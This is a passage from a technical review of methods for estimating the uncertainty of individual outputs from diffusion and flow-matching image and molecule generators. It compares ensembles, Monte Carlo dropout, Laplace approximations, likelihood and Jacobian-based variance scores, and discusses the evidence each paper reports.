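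The remaining disagreement is concentrated late in the run. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compares two models trained on separate images and given identical noisy inputs. The models agreed almost perfectly at high noise, where the layout forms. At low noise, the cosine similarity of their denoising directions fell to between 0.55 and 0.60 when each was trained on at least 10,000 images, and toward 0 with 1,000 or fewer. A modest spread between finished images may therefore reflect skin texture or background grain more than anything a user would call a mistake.

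Networks can also agree for reasons unrelated to output quality. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* shows that networks that are large relative to the dataset agree because they all reproduce the same training images, so an output with a very low $U$ may be a copy of a training image.

Wide disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement, because outputs from the same seed are usually similar. This is consistent with Jazbec and colleagues' finding that seeds whose outputs differ widely tend to give poor images, although their model versions came from a Laplace approximation around one trained model. A threshold set for one ensemble can't be reused for another, since the usual level of disagreement changes with the size of the training set.

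If the ensemble members are trained separately, the procedure fails for generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, two older families that turn a seed into an output in one run. Wang and colleagues point out that rotating the space of seeds leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, so two equally good networks can produce different pictures from the same seed. Disagreement would then be high for every output. Dropout avoids this problem because all its versions come from one trained network.

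### Does dropout measure missing knowledge?

There are good reasons to doubt the spread that dropout produces. Consider a single output computed as a weighted sum of hidden units $h_j$ with weights $w_j$. If each unit drops out with probability $p$ and the code rescales the survivors to compensate, the variance of the output is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 h_j^2.$$

The programmer picks $p$, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 with the weights held fixed multiplies the variance by nine. The formula doesn't include the amount of training data near the input, which can affect the variance only through the values of the weights and hidden units.

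Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether this indirect effect is enough. They fitted noisy curves with a gap in the middle of the data and compared dropout with a Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution directly on functions, and a Bayesian neural network, which puts one on the weights. Both Bayesian methods became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout's uncertainty stayed about the same everywhere. On a two-dimensional surface with a hole in the training data, dropout made large errors in the hole, but its variance was no higher there than elsewhere.

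Combining dropout networks trained from different random initial weights gave more sensible uncertainty estimates, because separately trained networks differed most where data were scarce. But this is an ensemble, so it requires the repeated training that dropout was supposed to avoid. These were small regression problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting dropout outright would take more experiments. Still, dropout missed a gap in the data on a one-dimensional curve, which is a reason to doubt its estimates on images.

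Two more criticisms of dropout come from work on image recognition. Müller and colleagues note that it is less effective in convolutional layers, which are common in image generators, because neighboring values there are correlated, so switching off one removes little information. Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, object that dropout varies a network's predictions by deleting features. When they increased the randomness in a network that labels the parts of an image, dropout's uncertainty spread broadly over the picture. With their alternative, which randomly switches between two activation functions, the uncertainty stayed near boundaries and actual errors.

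Deleting features also damages a generator's output. Razafindralambo and colleagues made 20 dropout versions of a CIFAR-10 model that had been trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. The FID was 4.83 with dropout off and 5.75 with it on, and averaging the 20 versions gave 5.85. Picking one version at random for each image gave 7.47, and picking a new one at every step gave 8.21. They don't state how they handled the masks, but those last two rules come closest to keeping one mask for the whole image and redrawing it at every step. Either way, the spread is measured across generators that are worse than the one whose output the user wants to judge. They didn't try the method on their FFHQ model because it had been trained without dropout.

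Dropout has had one clear success in generation, on a different task. Wan, Qu and Liu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation*, use it to correct a diffusion sampler for molecules, where a small displacement of an atom can make the structure chemically invalid. At each step the sampler adds noise with a planned variance $\sigma_t^2$. If the network's noise prediction is uncertain, with variance $s_t^2$, the total variance becomes $\sigma_t^2 + \kappa_t^2 s_t^2$, where $\kappa_t$ is a factor set by the noise schedule. The states then spread more than they should in theory, and the excess builds up from step to step. Wan and colleagues estimate $s_t^2$ with dropout and compensate for the excess, which consistently improved the molecules across several existing models. They chose dropout because training several large generators would take too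 much compute.

This result is consistent with the criticism. Correcting a sampler requires roughly the right amount of uncertainty at each step, and an estimate that is nearly the same for every molecule might well provide that. Dropout looks weakest at capturing the differences between molecules, which a ranking depends on.

### When to trust each method

Disagreement among an ensemble's members is some evidence of error when the members were trained separately, all received the same noise, and disagree strongly on one output compared with the ensemble's other outputs. It can reveal more kinds of error if the members were also trained on different samples of the data, as in the regression experiments of Jiménez and colleagues. Five members may be enough for whole classes or prompts, where the user can average over many seeds, but often not for single outputs.

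Monte Carlo dropout is worth using only if the generator was trained with dropout, each mask is kept for a whole trajectory, and the resulting score has identified bad outputs in a set whose quality someone has already checked. Without such a test, the curve-fitting results are reason enough not to rank outputs by this score.

Both methods can be checked with little compute by splitting ten versions into two groups of five and ranking the same outputs with each group. If the two rankings barely correlate, five versions are too few and the order is mostly noise. If they correlate well, the score is repeatable, but it may still be wrong, because an error shared by all ten networks would affect both rankings.

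## Approximating the distribution over weights after training

The Laplace approximation estimates which other weights would have fitted the training data about as well as the trained ones, giving a distribution of plausible models. It needs only one ordinary trained network, whereas an ensemble needs several training runs and Monte Carlo dropout needs a network that already uses dropout. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) argued for its wider use in deep learning, partly because it works even on a network downloaded from the internet.

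### From one network to a distribution

The approximation takes four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, until the loss $L(\theta)$ reaches a minimum at the weights $\hat\theta$.
2. Treat $\exp(-L(\theta))$ as the relative plausibility of any other weights $\theta$. This follows from Bayes' rule if the squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise in the data and the usual penalty on large weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior.
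3. Near the minimum, replace the loss with a quadratic function, $L(\theta) \approx L(\hat\theta) + \frac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H (\theta-\hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
4. The plausibility is now a Gaussian distribution with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. Weights can vary a lot in directions where the loss is flat, and little where it is steep.

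Suppose the last layer of a network multiplies each hidden unit $h_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results. With the noise level and the prior both set to 1, and ignoring correlations between weights, the variance of $w_j$ is $1/(1+\sum_n h_{nj}^2)$, where $n$ runs over the training items. If one unit had the value 1 for 9,999 training items and 0 for the rest, its weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. For a second unit that had the value 1 for only three items, the standard deviation is 0.5, so an output that relies on this unit is much more uncertain. Dropout's variance formula has no term that depends on the amount of data.

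The full Hessian of an image generator is impractically large. UViT, one of the models Jazbec and colleagues tested, has about 500 million weights, so its Hessian would have $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ entries. The usual shortcut is to fix every layer except the last, which has about 18,000 weights in UViT, and to keep only the diagonal of the Hessian. Jazbec and colleagues estimated these 18,000 diagonal entries from 2% of the training images. The last layer is also convenient because the output is usually linear in its weights, so a Gaussian distribution over those weights gives an exactly Gaussian distribution over the output.

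This is why the method suits large pretrained models. *Active Learning for Channel Knowledge Map Construction via Bayesian Inference Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it for a diffusion model of radio channels because retraining would have taken a lot of time and computation. However, the Gaussian covers only weights close to those of one trained network, so it would miss a very different solution that a second training run might find.

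A user can get a confidence score from the distribution in two main ways. One is to draw several sets of weights and run a full trajectory with each, as with an ensemble. The other is to follow one trajectory and calculate how much variance the uncertain weights add at each step.

### Carrying the variance along one trajectory

Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, took the second route for diffusion models, using a last-layer Laplace approximation. One step of a standard diffusion sampler is

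$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t - b_t \epsilon_t + \text{fresh noise with variance } \beta_t,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the network's noise prediction, the noise schedule sets $a_t$, $b_t$ and $\beta_t$, and $t$ counts down to 0 at the finished image. If the prediction is uncertain, the variance of each pixel follows

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{t-1}) = a_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_t) + b_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon_t) - 2a_tb_t\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_t,\epsilon_t) + \beta_t.$$

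The calculation starts with zero variance at the seed and applies this rule until the image is finished. The image's uncertainty score is the sum of the variances of its pixels.

The covariance is hard to estimate. It describes how the noise prediction responds when the state has shifted, which determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. Kou and colleagues estimate it by drawing ten states from the current Gaussian distribution and running the network on each. To save time, they usually update the uncertainty at only some steps and set the covariance and $\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon_t)$ to zero at the others. Sampling then takes at most twice as long as usual.

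Keeping the 50,000 least uncertain of 60,000 ImageNet images generated with UViT gave a small improvement. The FID was 6.81, against 7.24 for a random selection, and precision rose from 0.698 to 0.705. Lao Beyer and Karaman adapted the method to flow matching and found a mild gain in precision on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. In their experiments, the Spearman correlation between the uncertainty of small image patches and the patches' distance from real ones was 0.51 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.18 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

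FLARE, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in February 2026, uses a shorter rule:

$$\Sigma_{t-1} = a_t^2\,\Sigma_t + b_t^2\,J_t \Sigma_\theta J_t^\top.$$

$\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the state, and $\Sigma_\theta$ is the Laplace covariance of the weights. $J_t$ contains the derivatives of the noise prediction with respect to the weights, not the state. The score is the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Sigma_0$.

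| Source of variance | BayesDiff | FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from earlier steps, rescaled | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Uncertain weights at the current step | Last layer only | Random subset of all weights |
| Covariance between the state and the noise prediction | Estimates it with extra network evaluations | Drops it |
| Fresh noise from the sampler | Keeps it | Drops it |

Gupta and colleagues drop the sampler's noise because it would be there even if the model were perfect. Dropping it is reasonable but may not explain much of the difference between the two methods. The noise adds the same $\beta_t$ to every output, so by itself it can't change their ranking. When they switched to a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise, BayesDiff still failed on their test data.

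Dropping the covariance is harder to justify. Gupta and colleagues tested this on two small problems and found that including the covariance changed the score by about 0.005% or less on average. But they tested only the direct effect of different weights on the noise prediction, not the prediction's response to a shifted state. That response sends nearby trajectories to opposite outputs at a fork.

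This can matter a lot, for example when the dataset has a single item. A perfect network moves every trajectory to that item, so an early shift disappears by the end. Under FLARE's rule, a shift that occurs when the signal is at a tenth of its final strength instead grows tenfold.

FLARE's score is effectively a sum of how much the model's weights affect the noise prediction at each step, with each step weighted according to the noise schedule. With the cosine schedule that Gupta and colleagues use, a step nine-tenths of the way to pure noise counts over a thousand times as much as one near the finished output. The score may still be useful for ranking, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much the finished outputs would vary.

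### Which weights to vary

Gupta and colleagues mainly argue that a last-layer approximation misses uncertainty that arises earlier in the network. In the example with two hidden units, the earlier layers might respond to a six-fingered hand by activating the unit that was active for 9,999 training items. The last layer's weight for that unit is well determined, so the output would get a low uncertainty. The uncertainty should be about the earlier layers, which treated an unusual hand as familiar, but the approximation holds their weights fixed.

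FLARE instead picks a random subset of weights from the whole network, then computes and inverts the Hessian for those weights alone. Gupta and colleagues prove that the error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of weights picked. Using only the last layer's weights has no such guarantee. The proof assumes that the network has at least as many weights as there are numbers in the training data. One of their datasets has 640,000 numbers, while the network has 72,496 weights. The guarantee doesn't apply there if the Hessian uses the whole dataset, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

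The first experiment used points in nine tight clusters on a three-by-three grid. As in Aithal and colleagues' work, a diffusion model trained on these points also generated some in the empty space between clusters. BayesDiff gave the points between clusters low uncertainty, and a last-layer version of FLARE gave them even lower uncertainty. FLARE gave them high uncertainty, so an uncertainty threshold removed them.

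The other experiments used three kinds of synthetic time series. Gupta and colleagues trained a classifier to tell generated series from real ones, then measured how much closer its accuracy came to chance when they kept only the generated series with the lowest uncertainty. For example, if accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, filtering has closed half the gap to the 50% expected from guessing.

| Time series | BayesDiff | Last-layer version | FLARE |
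|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves of two opposite signs | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Waves of rising frequency | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Waves that die away | 10% | −19% | 85% |

(For the last FLARE result, the text of the paper gives 76% instead of the 85% in its table.)

On the waves of rising frequency, FLARE did better with 4,412 weights than the last-layer method did with 10,320. This supports the claim that the location of the weights in the network matters. But UViT is about 7,000 times larger than the largest network in these tests, and the filtering discarded half of the sine waves and three-quarters of the waves of rising frequency. Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested FLARE on images.

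### Running several sets of weights

Jazbec and colleagues use the same last-layer Laplace approximation as BayesDiff but leave the sampler unchanged. They compute their score, generative uncertainty, as for an ensemble, with $M=5$ sets of last-layer weights drawn from this approximation as the members. The features come from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They combine the feature variances $s_k^2$ into an entropy rather than adding them up. Up to a constant, the entropy is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \ln(s_k^2 + 10^{-6})$, with the variances taken over the five images and a sixth generated with the original weights.

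Each set of weights stays fixed for a whole trajectory, like a dropout mask drawn once and kept, whereas BayesDiff draws a new noise prediction at every step. The user receives the image from the original weights, and the other five sets are used only to score it. The score requires more than one pass, although settings that use less compute keep most of the benefit.

To test the score, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 ImageNet images with UViT and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They compared the result with a random selection, with BayesDiff, and with two scores that don't use model uncertainty, realism and rarity. The realism score is high for images close to real ones in the feature space of the Inception network, and the rarity score is high for images that are unusual compared with real ones. Both scores need a reference set of real images.

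| How the 10,000 images were chosen | FID | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.46 | 60.94 | 73.82 |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.77 | 73.72 |
| Generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.14 | 71.92 |
| Realism | 8.24 | 70.29 | 69.12 |
| Rarity | 8.37 | 67.21 | 67.76 |
| Realism and rarity | 8.26 | 69.01 | 69.86 |
| Generative uncertainty and realism | 7.60 | 68.33 | 69.75 |
| Generative uncertainty and rarity | 7.56 | 67.48 | 70.18 |

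Generative uncertainty improved FID much more than BayesDiff did. On a flow matching model, it also lowered FID from 11.80 to 10.48 and raised precision from 61.04% to 64.71%.

Recall falls because some of the 1,000 ImageNet classes have higher uncertainty on average, so filtering removes more of their images and changes the mix of classes. The images with the lowest uncertainty also tend to be textbook examples of their class. Someone who wants varied images of every class could rank the images within each class instead.

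Precision is the share of images that count as realistic, so the share among the 2,000 discarded images can be calculated from the table. About 45% of the images that generative uncertainty discarded would have counted as realistic, compared with 61% of all the images. It therefore did better than discarding images at random, but still removed many that were acceptable by this measure. The share of discarded images that would have counted as realistic is about 57% for BayesDiff and 14% for realism.

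Realism leads in precision partly because precision also measures whether an image lies close to real ones in a feature space. But generative uncertainty isn't clearly better on FID either. On ADM, an older diffusion model, realism reached 9.76 and generative uncertainty 10.14, against 11.31 for a random selection. If good reference images are available, computing a simple distance to them is a strong alternative to running five extra trajectories.

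Combining generative uncertainty with either realism or rarity, by adding each image's ranks under the two scores, gave the best FID on both models. Combining realism with rarity helped little because they measure nearly the same thing, with a Spearman correlation of −0.85. Generative uncertainty had a correlation of only −0.27 with realism and 0.38 with rarity, so it adds information that distance to real images doesn't provide. A chemist looking for new crystals may also want to avoid realism and rarity, because a score based on distance from known examples would penalize novelty.

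### Why pixels mislead

Jazbec and colleagues inspected images ranked by BayesDiff and found that the most uncertain mostly had cluttered backgrounds, while the least uncertain mostly had clear ones. Some of the least uncertain images had visible faults, and a good picture of a dog was among the most uncertain. Kou and colleagues had noticed the same pattern and described their score as a likely indicator of clutter.

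As with the striped shirt, a slight shift in fine detail changes many pixels without making the picture better or worse. A hedge has far more fine detail than a plain sky, so a sum over pixels mostly measures how much fine detail a picture contains. An extra leg on a dog against a plain sky might add less to the sum than a hedge does.

The pixel version of generative uncertainty also ranked images by clutter, and the model's likelihood was higher for simple images with clean backgrounds. Selecting ADM images by likelihood gave an FID of 11.86, slightly worse than choosing at random.

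### Does the gain come from the weights or the features?

The pixel version of generative uncertainty failed with the same Laplace distribution, so CLIP features may explain most of the CLIP version's success. Lao Beyer and Karaman's method predicts variance with a trained part of the network instead of a Laplace approximation. It matched generative uncertainty on ImageNet once they measured its spread in CLIP features.

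More direct evidence comes from molecule generation. *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models* (Seij, Naesseth and colleagues, 2026) follows one trajectory and, at some of the last steps, computes the noise prediction with several sets of weights sampled from a Laplace approximation over the final layers. The score is the average variance of these predictions, so it needs no image encoder or other learned feature space. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules with up to nine heavy atoms, the score's Spearman correlation with molecular stability was −0.28 for one model and −0.33 for another. The correlations for the models' likelihoods were only about half as strong. Generating 20,000 molecules and keeping the 10,000 least uncertain raised stability by about 10% for the first model.

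Seij and colleagues then replaced the Laplace covariance with random noise of equal size in every weight. The score's correlation with stability barely changed, from −0.284 to −0.269, and its correlation with chemical validity was slightly stronger. They conclude that the score behaves more like a measure of sensitivity than of epistemic uncertainty.

This is a serious problem for the usual explanation of these methods. The covariance is supposed to show which weights the training data leave undetermined, but here it made almost no difference. An output may simply be more likely to be bad when small changes to the network in almost any direction change the prediction. Gupta and colleagues' results show that the choice of weights can matter, but they didn't compare FLARE with plain noise in the same random subset, so their gain could come from disturbing the earlier layers, whatever the shape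 of the distribution.

Seij and colleagues also found that the steps closest to the finished molecule were the most informative, whereas FLARE's rule gives the most weight to the noisiest steps. Anyone adapting either method should test which steps to include.

The results on molecules also show that a learned feature space isn't always necessary. For small molecules, variation in the raw numbers is itself relevant to quality because the exact positions of the atoms matter so much. But the score gave no meaningful improvement on GEOM-Drugs, a dataset of larger, drug-like molecules. Seij and colleagues suggest comparing these larger molecules using features from a pretrained molecular encoder, the equivalent of using CLIP for images.

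For photographs, the evidence suggests that the choice of features matters more than the exact distribution of weights. A direct test would score the same images twice in CLIP features, once with weights drawn from the Laplace approximation and once with weights perturbed by plain noise of a similar size. If both methods selected equally good images, users would not need to compute the Hessian.

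## Reading uncertainty from the derivatives of a trained model

For small molecules, Seij and colleagues found that a fitted distribution over the weights predicted stability barely better than adding plain noise to the weights. If the model's sensitivity is what matters, a user may not need to vary the weights. Several scores use only the derivatives of one trained network, which describe how its velocity responds to a small change in the state. These scores need no retraining or second model.

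### Likelihood

The oldest of these scores is the likelihood, the probability density of an output under the model. The Gaussian formula gives the density of the seed. As the state moves, the density around it rises where nearby trajectories converge and falls where they spread apart, at a rate equal to the divergence. Adding up these changes gives

$$\log p_1(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{div}\, v(x_t,t)\, dt.$$

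If a one-dimensional flow moves every seed to a tenth of its original distance from zero, the integral is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and the density rises tenfold.

Discarding the outputs with the lowest density can fail because likelihood often ranks images in a strange order. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an earlier kind of flow model, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then computed the likelihood of photographs of house numbers, which the model had never seen. The house numbers were more likely, at 2.389 bits per color value against 3.464 for CIFAR-10 test images (fewer bits mean a higher likelihood). Each image has 3,072 color values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other families of generative model had the same problem. In a model trained on house numbers, CIFAR-10 images were not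 more likely, so the effect favors certain kinds of images rather than unfamiliar images in general.

De Kruiff and colleagues cite this result to argue that likelihood does not indicate how reliable an individual output is. The evidence is indirect, because Nalisnick and colleagues tested real images from another dataset, not a model's own outputs.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that searches for the most likely images a diffusion model can make. It returned blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring real photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. They also used the size of each image as a compressed PNG file as a simple measure of its detail, and found that likelihood fell as file size rose, with a correlation of 97%. The 1,344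 images in this test included heavily blurred copies, which probably strengthened the correlation. But their follow-up on flow models, *Devil is in the Details* (2025), still found a correlation of up to 84% for a large ImageNet model.

The most likely item can be one that almost never occurs. For example, the most likely list of 3,072 random Gaussian numbers is all zeros, which as an image would be a uniform gray square. Yet practically every list drawn at random lies about 55 units away from it, because there are so many more lists at that distance. A typical output is therefore far less likely than the most likely one, and being closer to the maximum doesn't make an output better.

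Karczewski and colleagues point out that extremely unlikely images tend to be broken, so a very low likelihood is some evidence of poor quality. But the most richly textured images rank just above the broken ones, and a user who discards the bottom fifth would lose many of those too. Likelihoods also differ by class. For ImageNet, the distributions for "fox" and "whistle" clearly differ, so a single threshold would change the mix of subjects. This fits the result that selecting images by likelihood gave a slightly worse FID than selecting at random.

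### Endpoint variance from the Jacobian

Likelihood adds up the divergence over the whole run. The derivatives at a single moment are also informative, because they give the endpoint variance exactly if the velocity field is exact. Lv, Xing and colleagues derive this for flow matching in *Uncertainty in a Single Pass*. A shorter derivation takes three steps:

1. The mean endpoint $m$ at state $x$ and time $t$ averages the data points $x_1$ with the same weights as the exact velocity, proportional to $\exp(-\|x - t x_1\|^2/2(1-t)^2)$.
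2. If the state moves slightly, the logarithm of each weight changes at the rate $t(x_1 - m)/(1-t)^2$. Data points in the direction of the move gain weight, and those on the other side lose it. The mean therefore shifts by $\partial m/\partial x = \frac{t}{(1-t)^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1 \mid x)$.
3. The velocity is $v = (m-x)/(1-t)$, so $m = x + (1-t)v$. Its derivative is $I + (1-t)J$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is the Jacobian of the velocity.

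Setting the two expressions for the derivative equal gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1 \mid x) = \frac{(1-t)^2}{t}\left(I + (1-t)J\right).$$

The derivative is larger when the possible endpoints lie farther apart, because reweighting them then moves their mean more.

In the two-point example, the slope of the velocity at $t=0.5$ and $x=0.5$ is −0.32, so the formula gives a variance of $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.32) = 0.42$. Computing the variance directly from the two endpoints and their probabilities gives the same value.

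A similar result was already known for diffusion. Manor and Michaeli (2023), in *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising*, show that when Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is added to an item, the covariance of the possible originals is $\sigma^2$ times the Jacobian of the best denoiser. They trace the relation between this covariance and second derivatives to a 2011 paper by Gribonval. Dividing a flow matching state by $t$ gives an item plus noise with standard deviation $(1-t)/t$, and substituting this for $\sigma$ in their formula gives the formula above.

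Manor and Michaeli also use the derivatives to find the directions in which the possible originals differ most. For a noisy photograph of a face, these directions included the color of the moustache, the thickness of the lips and how far the mouth was open. These are much more informative to a user than a single number. Higher derivatives give higher moments of the distribution, and the fourth moment can be enough to show that the possibilities fall into two separate groups. In principle this could distinguish a fork from ordinary fine detail, which a variance cannot do.

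Researchers disagree on what to call this covariance. *Local Epistemic Uncertainty Guided Active Sampling for Plug-and-play Diffusive Image Restoration* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same covariance for diffusion and calls it epistemic. Under the law of total covariance, it belongs in the aleatoric term because it is the variance within one model.

The label matters little for their purpose, restoring damaged photographs. They smooth the image more where the variance is high, and take longer steps when the total variance is low. *Training-Free Refinement of Flow Matching with Divergence-based Sampling* (Cha, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses the divergence to correct trajectories during generation. The relevant quantity for these decisions is the spread of possible endpoints at the current state. Using it to rank finished outputs needs separate evidence.

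### Estimating the divergence with random signs

Computing the total endpoint variance requires only the divergence, which is the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries. Hutchinson's estimator estimates this sum without computing the whole matrix. It draws a vector $\epsilon$ whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, computes $\epsilon^\top J \epsilon$, and averages the result over several draws, called probes. The product $J\epsilon$ is the change in velocity when the state moves in the direction $\epsilon$, and automatic differentiation computes it in one pass.

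This works because each diagonal entry is multiplied by a sign squared, which is always 1. Each off-diagonal entry is multiplied by two independent signs, whose product averages to zero. Take the matrix

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose diagonal sums to −1.2. If the two signs are equal, the estimate is −0.2, and if they differ, it is −2.2. The average is right, but every single probe is off by 1. With 64 probes the typical error falls to 1/8.

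The same probes also give an uncertainty value for each pixel if we keep the entries of $\epsilon_i (J\epsilon)_i$ separate instead of adding them up. With few probes, the resulting maps were mostly noise. Lv and colleagues use 64 probes because adding more hardly changed the maps.

Manor and Michaeli avoid automatic differentiation, which takes a lot of memory for large images. They run the network on the state and on a slightly shifted copy, then divide the difference between the outputs by the size of the shift.

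### What the reconstruction tests measure

To test the formula, Lv and colleagues trained a MeanFlow model on CIFAR-10. MeanFlow is a one-step generator that learns the average velocity over any time interval, which is the ordinary velocity when the interval has zero length. They mixed real images with noise up to a time $t$, had the network estimate each original, and measured the squared error. They then checked whether images with higher uncertainty had larger errors.

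They compared the formula with four other scores, all computed for the same kind of network. The first came from an ensemble of five members, and the second from Monte Carlo dropout with 500 passes. The third used a last-layer Laplace approximation as a stand-in for BayesDiff. The fourth came from a component added to the network and trained to predict variance, modeled on Lao Beyer and Karaman's UA-Flow. The table gives the Spearman correlation between an image's uncertainty and its error.

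| Score | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.377 | 0.348 | 0.343 | 0.415 |
| Dropout | 0.424 | 0.456 | 0.483 | 0.493 |
| BayesDiff-style | 0.379 | 0.396 | 0.412 | 0.283 |
| UA-Flow-style | 0.562 | 0.733 | 0.839 | 0.833 |
| Jacobian formula | 0.679 | 0.856 | 0.938 | 0.966 |

The formula has a much smaller advantage within images. The correlation between its uncertainty and the error of individual pixels peaks at 0.407, at $t=0.7$, where dropout reaches 0.373. At $t=0.3$ and $t=0.4$, both dropout and the UA-Flow-style score do better. Some of the gap between the image and pixel figures comes from averaging. A pixel with high variance can still be correct by chance, but these chance effects even out over the 3,072 values in each image.

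The second dataset, BraTS, consists of brain scans with tumors. Lv and colleagues compared the most uncertain parts of each tumor region at $t=0.5$ with the tumor's outline, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. The formula did about as well as dropout, without needing a network that contains dropout. For the most uncertain 10%, the formula scored 0.672 and dropout 0.674. The scores were 0.681 and 0.676 for 20%, and 0.647 and 0.645 for 30%. The ensemble scored between 0.56 and 0.62.

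The correlations of up to 0.966 follow almost directly from the confidence score's definition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The sum of the diagonal of the endpoint covariance is the expected squared distance between the original and the mean endpoint. Because the network uses the mean endpoint as its estimate of the original, this sum is the expected value of the squared error measured in the test. With a perfect network, no other score computed from the same state could predict that error better on average.

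The test shows that a trained network's derivatives are accurate enough to use, which wasn't guaranteed, since training fits only the velocity. It provides little evidence about how well ensembles measure quality. Five perfect networks would always produce the same output, but they would still make errors in reconstructing a noisy image, because the noise has destroyed some of the information.

The tables don't show whether the score helps to rank generated images, because they all use real images with added noise. A generated image has no original to recover, so its reconstruction error isn't defined.

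There is also reason to expect the same bias toward smooth images that likelihood has. Let $U_t$ be the total endpoint variance at time $t$. Solving the covariance formula for the divergence and putting the result into the likelihood formula gives

$$\log p_1(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) + \text{constant} - \int \frac{t\,U_t}{(1-t)^3}\,dt.$$

(The integral stops at the same time shortly before $t=1$ for every output, which keeps the constant finite.) An image is therefore unlikely under the model exactly when its endpoint variance was high during generation, apart from the effect of the seed's density. Unlikely images are mostly detailed ones, so a ranking by accumulated endpoint variance would put detailed images at the bottom. A hedge is also harder to recover from noise than a plain sky, so a score that flags detailed images does better on the reconstruction test. PNG file size would be a useful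 baseline in that test because it might predict much of the error without any network.

Ranking outputs also requires choosing when to compute the variance. At the end of the run, the factor $(1-t)^2$ makes the variance zero for every output. Earlier, an output that passed close to a fork gets a high variance even if it is valid. Lv and colleagues note that getting the final output's uncertainty from an intermediate state would require carrying the covariance through the remaining steps.

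### The claim for one-step generators

Lv and colleagues argue that one-step generators remove this difficulty. Because the network goes straight from the seed to the finished image, they apply the formula at the seed and treat the result as the uncertainty of the output. The formula divides by $t$, so they use $t=0.01$ instead of $t=0$.

At $t=0.01$, the state is 99% noise, and nearly every item in the dataset is still a possible endpoint. In the two-point example, the exact variance at this time is 1.0000 for the seed 0, which lies on the fork, and 0.9996 for the seed 2, which is far from it, so their scores are nearly identical. As $t$ approaches 0, the formula gives the covariance of the whole dataset, which is the same for every seed. Lv and colleagues give this limit as their reason for keeping $t$ above zero.

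The small differences that remain are hard to measure. The factor in front of the formula is $0.99^2/0.01$, or about 98, so the part in brackets has to be close to zero to give the correct variance. In the two-point example, the exact slope of the velocity is about −1. If the network's slope is off by 0.01, the computed variance is off by 0.97, which is more than 2,000 times the real difference between the two seeds. An image has thousands of numbers, so its seed can carry somewhat more information than a single number does, but errors in the slope are magnified just as much.

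Lv and colleagues report that the computed variance can be negative at small $t$, and they replace negative totals with zero. A true variance is never negative, so a negative value means the error is larger than the variance itself. Replacing negative totals with zero would also make all those outputs tie for the lowest uncertainty.

The score may also miss errors made in the generating step, such as a sixth finger. The network generates the image from its average velocity over the whole interval from 0 to 1, but the score uses its velocity at the single time 0.01. Lv and colleagues explain that the formula is valid only for the velocity at a single time.

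The reported correlations don't settle whether the claim is true, because they start at $t=0.3$, where the factor is only 1.6. To support it, someone would have to generate images in one step, score them at $t=0.01$, and check whether those with higher uncertainty scores are worse. A simpler first check would be to score the same seeds with two separately trained networks. If the two rankings disagree, the score mostly measures the networks' errors.

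### Perturbing the state

De Vita and Belagiannis (2024), in *Diffusion Model Guided Sampling with Pixel-Wise Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, measure sensitivity without computing derivatives, and they did test their score on generated images. At a given step of a diffusion run, their method works as follows:

1. Use the network's noise prediction to estimate the finished image.
2. Add fresh noise to this estimate, at the level that belongs to the current step. Do this five times.
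3. Run the network on all five noisy images, and compute the variance of its noise predictions for each pixel.

The method does this at steps 45 to 48 of a 50-step run, where the variance differs most between images, and adds up the results. This takes 20 extra network evaluations. The original trajectory continues unchanged, so the run still produces only one finished image.

De Vita and Belagiannis call the score aleatoric uncertainty, or AU. It differs from the Jacobian formula in that some of the variance it measures comes from correct predictions. The five noisy images contain different noise, so a network that predicts the noise perfectly should give five different answers.

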